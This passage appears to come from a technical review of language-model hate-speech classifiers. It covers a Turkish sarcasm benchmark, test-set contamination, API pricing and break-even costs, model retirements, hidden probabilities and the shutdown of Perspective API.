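In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) tested classifiers on 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site. Between April and June 2026 they looked for hostile discussions of Greeks, Jews, Israelis, immigrants and refugees. Three annotators labelled each entry for hate and sarcasm. In one sarcastic but harmless entry, the writer answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world with "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers". In a hateful one, the writer pretends to sympathise with Syrians, saying they need a rest at the beach after all that fighting.

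GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 received a Turkish definition of hate speech but no examples. The BERTurk model in the table was trained on an existing Turkish hate-speech dataset that covers similar target groups, and its figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Plain entries: hateful ones caught | Plain entries: harmless ones flagged | Sarcastic entries: hateful ones caught | Sarcastic entries: harmless ones flagged |
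|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 26% | 82% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 98% | 42% | 76% | 60% |
| BERTurk | 79% | 14% | 37% | 15% |

BERTurk missed most of the sarcastic hate speech, presumably because the wording looked friendly. The prompted models caught most of it but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often political jokes and criticism. Overall, GPT-4.1 classified 62% of the sarcastic entries correctly and BERTurk 63%.

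GPT-4.1's F1 for hateful entries fell from 0.90 to 0.67, only 0.03 above the score from flagging every sarcastic entry as hateful. Llama 3.3 scored 0.62, below that 0.64 baseline. These models apparently detected hostility or mockery but did not identify its target.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu advise against using the results to rank fine-tuned models against prompted ones. The set is small, and they chose discussions where hate was likely, so 52% of the entries are hateful. Comparing each model's results on plain and sarcastic entries is more reliable.

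### What newer labels show about contamination

SarcasTraps is the cleanest of these tests. Its annotators worked in 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, and the authors share the data only on request, so the model cannot have memorised the labels. It may have read some of the entries, since the collection dates don't tell when users wrote them. GPT-4.1's 0.90 on plain entries is therefore good evidence that a prompted model can recognise open hate in Turkish without having seen the answers. (Flagging everything would score 0.71 there.)

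Leaked labels are also unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result in German, because HOCON34k came out in 2024 and the version of GPT-4o tested dates from May that year. In the Turkish refugee test, some tweets discuss looting after an earthquake, probably the one in February 2023, which happened after text-davinci-003 was trained.

GPT-5.1 may have trained on some of the tweets in the Twitter sample. Although the sample was published in 2026, the tweets are three years older than the model, and about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months after posting. The model is less likely to have learned the labels. The *HateDay* annotations have been on Hugging Face since 2024, but the files that Tonneau and colleagues deposited in 2026 identify tweets by number and leave out the text, so a model would have to match the labels to the text to learn anything from them. GPT-5.1's very low precision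 gives no sign that it did.

These tests don't show how much contamination raised scores on older benchmarks. A drop from HatEval to a new dataset could come from differences in language, platform, annotation rules or the share of hateful posts. Researchers comparing scores by release date can similarly confuse leakage with difficulty. They can adjust for the share of hateful posts by comparing recall and the percentage of harmless posts flagged, since neither depends directly on how common hate is, but they can't calculate away the other differences.

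SarcasTraps shows how large those differences can be. GPT-4.1's F1 was 23 points lower on the sarcastic entries than on the plain ones, even though both come from the same forum and the same annotators, and GPT-4.1 had not seen the labels of either. If the plain entries had been an old public benchmark and the sarcastic ones its new replacement, the drop would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

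The same study comes close to the kind of test that HatEval needs, with a fine-tuned model as the control. Metin and Keküllüoğlu ran their fine-tuned models on two older Turkish test sets and the plain entries, but ran GPT-4.1 only on the new data. BERTurk's recall was 68% on the older test set that matched its training data and 79% on the plain entries, so the new entries were not harder for it to catch. To complete the comparison, GPT-4.1 would need to be run on that older set too.

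## Cost and opacity of models reached through an API

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants to run it on that older Turkish test set has until then. The owner of a hosted model controls its price, its version and what information users receive with each answer. For many labelling jobs, the price is now so low that the version and the information matter more.

### Labelling a million posts

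OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens (the prompt), a higher one for output tokens (the reply), and a reduced one for cached input, meaning the repeated opening of a prompt that its servers have recently processed. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer, count as output. Prices are per million tokens, so the cost of a million posts in dollars is

$$C = p_{\text{in}} n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{cached}} n_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}} n_{\text{out}}$$

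where each $p$ is a price and each $n$ is the number of tokens per post. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. With a zero-shot prompt of 100 tokens and a five-token answer, a million posts cost $10 plus $2.50.

The table applies the formula to four models, using the September 2026 rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* for the other three. A 12-shot prompt has 600 tokens, 500 of which are the same for every post. The reasoning columns include a guessed 200 reasoning tokens per post, and the other columns include none.

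| Model | Zero-shot | 12-shot | 12-shot, cached | Zero-shot, reasoning | 12-shot, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $12.50 | $62.50 | $17.50 | $112.50 | $162.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | $35 | $160 | $47.50 | $435 | $560 |
| GPT-5.1 | $175 | $800 | $237.50 | $2,175 | $2,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not possible | not possible | not possible | $11,250 | $16,250 |

The table lists no costs without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra because users cannot switch its reasoning off. For the other models, reasoning adds more to the cost than including the twelve examples in the prompt. Reasoning makes GPT-5-mini's zero-shot bill twelve times as large.

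The costs in the cached column may be too low. OpenAI has traditionally cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so a 600-token prompt might not qualify, and a longer prompt that does could be cheaper. With 1,100 shared tokens instead of 500, GPT-6 Luna would cost about $23.50, compared with $62.50 for the shorter prompt at full price.

These prices have fallen much from earlier levels. At the listed rate for gpt-4-0613, the GPT-4 version Bauer's group tested, the same job would cost $3,300 zero-shot and $18,300 with twelve examples.

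### When a small model becomes cheaper

A team can instead fine-tune a small model and run it on a rented GPU. *From Specialization to Generalization* reports that training HIPPO, a model with four billion weights, took about a day on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The other figures here are assumptions: the GPU costs $3 an hour and labels 100 posts a second, and the team needs 5,000 new training posts, each judged by three people at ten cents a judgement.

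The labels then cost $1,500 and the training $72. Running the model takes 2.8 hours per million posts, or about $8.30. If the hosted model costs $C$ per million, the small model becomes cheaper after

$$V = \frac{1{,}500 + 72}{C - 8.3}$$

million posts. The last column below leaves out the $1,500, for a team that trains only on public datasets, as HIPPO's developers did.

| Hosted alternative | Cost per million posts | Break-even with new labels | Break-even with public labels |
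|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | $12.50 | 377 million | 17 million |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | $35 | 59 million | 2.7 million |
| GPT-5-mini, 12-shot | $160 | 10 million | 470,000 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot with reasoning | $435 | 3.7 million | 170,000 |
| GPT-5.1, zero-shot with reasoning | $2,175 | 730,000 | 33,000 |

For a single job of a million posts with new labels, the hosted model is cheaper in every row but the last. The price of labels mostly determines this result because labels make up 95% of the fixed cost. Public labels are free, but a model trained only on them won't have learned the team's own policy.

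When the hosted price is close to the cost of GPU time, small changes in speed or price determine which is cheaper. At 50 posts a second instead of 100, the GPU would cost about $17 per million posts, more than GPT-6 Luna's zero-shot price at any volume. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a half-price rate for slower processing, which lowers GPT-6 Luna's price to $6.25 per million posts, less than the GPU would cost even at 100 posts a second. However, a RoBERTa-size model that labelled 1,000 posts a second would lower the first break-even point from 377 million posts to about 130 million.

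The estimate also assumes that the team rents the GPU only while labelling posts. A moderation service that must respond at any hour would pay about $2,160 a month for the GPU, however few posts arrive. At that price, GPT-5-mini without reasoning is cheaper up to about 62 million posts a month, even before counting the cost of the labels. Including engineers' time, which the estimate leaves out, would also favour the hosted model.

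Classification mistakes can easily cost more than either option. If a classifier wrongly flags one more harmless post in every hundred, moderators must read about 10,000 more posts per million, which costs $1,000 at ten cents each. Over 1.5 million posts, a fine-tuned model that avoids those false alarms would save nearly as much as its labels cost, whatever OpenAI charges.

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, say that checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive. Prices support the claim about expense for strong models but not for the cheapest. Labelling the 375 million tweets and retweets of one day in September 2022 would cost about $4,700 with GPT-6 Luna and $816,000 with GPT-5.1 and reasoning. Kath and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small model checks everything and passes only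 the difficult posts to a large one. If it passed on 3.2% of that day's posts, labelling them with GPT-5.1 would cost about $26,000. However, the large model never checks the hateful posts that the small one misses, and on the Twitter sample the top-scoring 3.2% contained only about half of the hateful tweets.

### What a larger model adds

A team with labelled posts could also fine-tune a larger model. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) compared RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights, with gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model with 20 billion, in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*. They fine-tuned both models rather than prompting them, making ten passes through the same labelled posts, and used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

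| Dataset | RoBERTa, macro-F1 | gpt-oss-20b, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, AUC | gpt-oss-20b, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Corpus (mostly implicit hate) | 0.480 | 0.483 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gab and Reddit | 0.902 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.911 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| Merged | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.918 | 0.858 |

gpt-oss-20b has 160 times as many weights and scores 0.3 to 1.0 points higher in macro-F1. The paper reports results from one random split of the data, so differences this small could be due to chance. Gemma-7B and DeBERTa scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-20b on Hate Corpus, although the paper reports that gpt-oss-20b had the highest macro-F1 on every dataset.

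The AUC figures for RoBERTa and gpt-oss-20b are probably not comparable, so RoBERTa's much higher AUC may not mean that it is much better at ranking posts from least to most hateful. The figures for gpt-oss-20b seem to be calculated from its final yes-or-no answers rather than from scores, which makes AUC equal to the average of the two classes' recall. On Gab and Reddit, where 36% of posts are hateful, an average recall of 0.911 and the reported accuracy of 0.919 would give a macro-F1 of 0.912, which is exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives a recall above 1, which is impossible, so its AUC must come from scores.

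The highest accuracy in the paper, 98.2% on Stormfront, comes from Delta TF-IDF, a simple word-counting method, rather than from either model. Nge's group had added altered copies of posts to its training data. Its macro-F1 was also 98.2%. The two scores would be unlikely to match on Stormfront's test posts, only 11% of which are hateful, but they naturally match when the two classes are equal in size. They also match on the other three datasets. The altered copies probably got into the test data too, so the classifier had trained on near-copies of the posts it was scored on. If so, the test-set contamination came from the group's own data preparation, not from an outside company.

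The larger model adds little on these datasets when thousands of labels are available. Its main advantage is that it can also work without labels.

### Retired and changing models

Because OpenAI does not disclose its models' training data, nobody outside the company can search it for a test set. Replicating a study also requires the same model to remain available. The table lists the shutdown dates OpenAI has published for models tested in the studies above.

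| Model | Tested by | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Bauer and colleagues | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Bauer and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Weber and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | *From Specialization to Generalization* | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Umansky and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Metin and Keküllüoğlu | 14 January 2027 |
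| GPT-5.1 | Tonneau and colleagues | 1 April 2027 |

The comparison of HIPPO with GPT-5-mini came out in August 2026, so other researchers had about four months to repeat it. Umansky's fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini will become unavailable when the base model does. OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning system is already closed to new users, and no one will be able to train replacements through it after it stops accepting jobs from existing users on 6 January 2027.

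OpenAI promises in its policy to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a shorter period. It announced the January shutdowns of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

Access to a model does not always end on its official retirement date. In April 2025 a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was still available. Microsoft kept its own copy until January 2025, but planned to start moving customers on the default setting to a later version on 13 November 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. An experiment that used the default setting and ran past that date could have mixed two models without the researchers noticing.

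Some API model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026, so a paper that gives only that name does not identify the model tested. A model's behavior can also change under a fixed name. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the name, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

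Researchers can limit the problems caused by a model's withdrawal by publishing every prompt and raw answer. Others can then recalculate the scores, correct labels or look for memorised mistakes, although they can't try a new prompt. One user has already asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

### Hidden probabilities

A moderation team may want to flag only posts that are very likely to be hateful, or to flag anything suspicious for a human to read. If $p$ is the probability that a post is hateful, $c_m$ the cost of missing a hateful post and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm, then flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_f$ and ignoring the post has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Flagging is the better choice when

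$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

A team that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should flag posts whose estimated probability of being offensive is above 0.2, or above 0.8 if it considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. When a model returns only "yes" or "no", the threshold is already set, and the team can shift it only by rewording the prompt and testing the effect.

An adjustable threshold would be particularly useful here because models have consistent biases. Kath and colleagues cite work in which, across several datasets and prompts, Flan-T5 and another instruction-tuned model labelled too few posts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 labelled too many. A threshold chosen on a few hundred labelled posts could correct much of this bias.

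OpenAI has reduced users' access to probabilities in its most capable models. Bauer's group could get some probabilities but not the complete distribution, and had to force a label with logit_bias. GPT-6 Astra returns no probabilities. OpenAI's Decisions API, released in October 2026, returns answers in a fixed format, so users no longer have to force a label, but its announcement does not mention probabilities.

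A user can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the share of "yes" answers. Asking twenty times per post would raise the cost of zero-shot classification with GPT-6 Luna from $12.50 to $250 per million posts, and the estimate would still typically be off by 0.11 for a post on which the model is evenly split. The share of "yes" answers measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

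### The end of Perspective API

A field that relies on one provider's tool can lose access to it. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API, the free toxicity detector that several of the studies above used for comparison, on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind and offers no direct help with migration.

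Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. Researchers used it to measure abuse online, to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to evaluate the models' output. After the API shuts down, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements.

Many results obtained with Jigsaw's Perspective API have been hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts set with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a safety benchmark. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken the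 effect of Jigsaw's update for an improvement in safety.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, so users can set a threshold, but the score is easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted it to data in which half of the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on such data, or odds of 4 to 1, the same score on a site where 1% of comments are toxic would mean odds of 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%. Many studies nevertheless used a fixed cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting it.

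Hartmann's group has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers with these scores, but they cannot use the archive to score new posts. The group also asks Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. Meta set a precedent for handing over a service instead of closing it when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

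Some users are replacing Perspective with another hosted service. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among people who run online forums, recommends switching to a prompted language model. These users still depend on a provider. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation endpoint has the same weakness, because its "latest" model can change while keeping the same name.

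### The case for hosted models

Hosted models are still attractive because a team can start on the day it writes its policy, without training data or a GPU. The team does need some labelled posts to test the prompt, but at the prices assumed above, a test set of 1,000 posts costs $300, a fifth of the price of the training set.

Changing the policy is also much easier. A newspaper that decides to allow swearing but forbid attacks on refugees can edit a paragraph and rerun the test, whereas with a fine-tuned model it may have to relabel thousands of comments. Kath and colleagues make a similar point about new slang and coded insults, which can spread faster than people can label examples.

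A hosted model can also label the training data for a small classifier. Kath and colleagues describe a study of media bias in which several language models voted on 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels performed almost as well as those trained on experts' labels, and better than the language models that had produced the labels. GPT-6 Luna could label that many short posts for about 60 cents, which would remove most of the fixed cost in the break-even calculation. Hate speech may be harder to label than media bias, though, and a classifier trained this way can inherit any bias that the voting models share.

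### Open weights and open data

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid several of these problems. A team can keep the same version indefinitely, read its probabilities and set its own threshold. If the team runs the model on its own computers, the test posts don't reach a company that might train on them. The team can still prompt the model without training it, and change the policy by editing the prompt. However, it has to pay for a GPU and someone to maintain it.

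The weights of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 are public, but their training data is not, so researchers can't look up whether HIPPO's base model was trained on HatEval. They can use the model's probabilities to run statistical tests for contamination, but those tests are often unreliable.

Researchers can search directly for test-set contamination only when a model's training data is public, as with Pythia and OLMo 2. They could search that data for HatEval's tweets and labels before testing the model, and keep the data and weights so that others can repeat the work.
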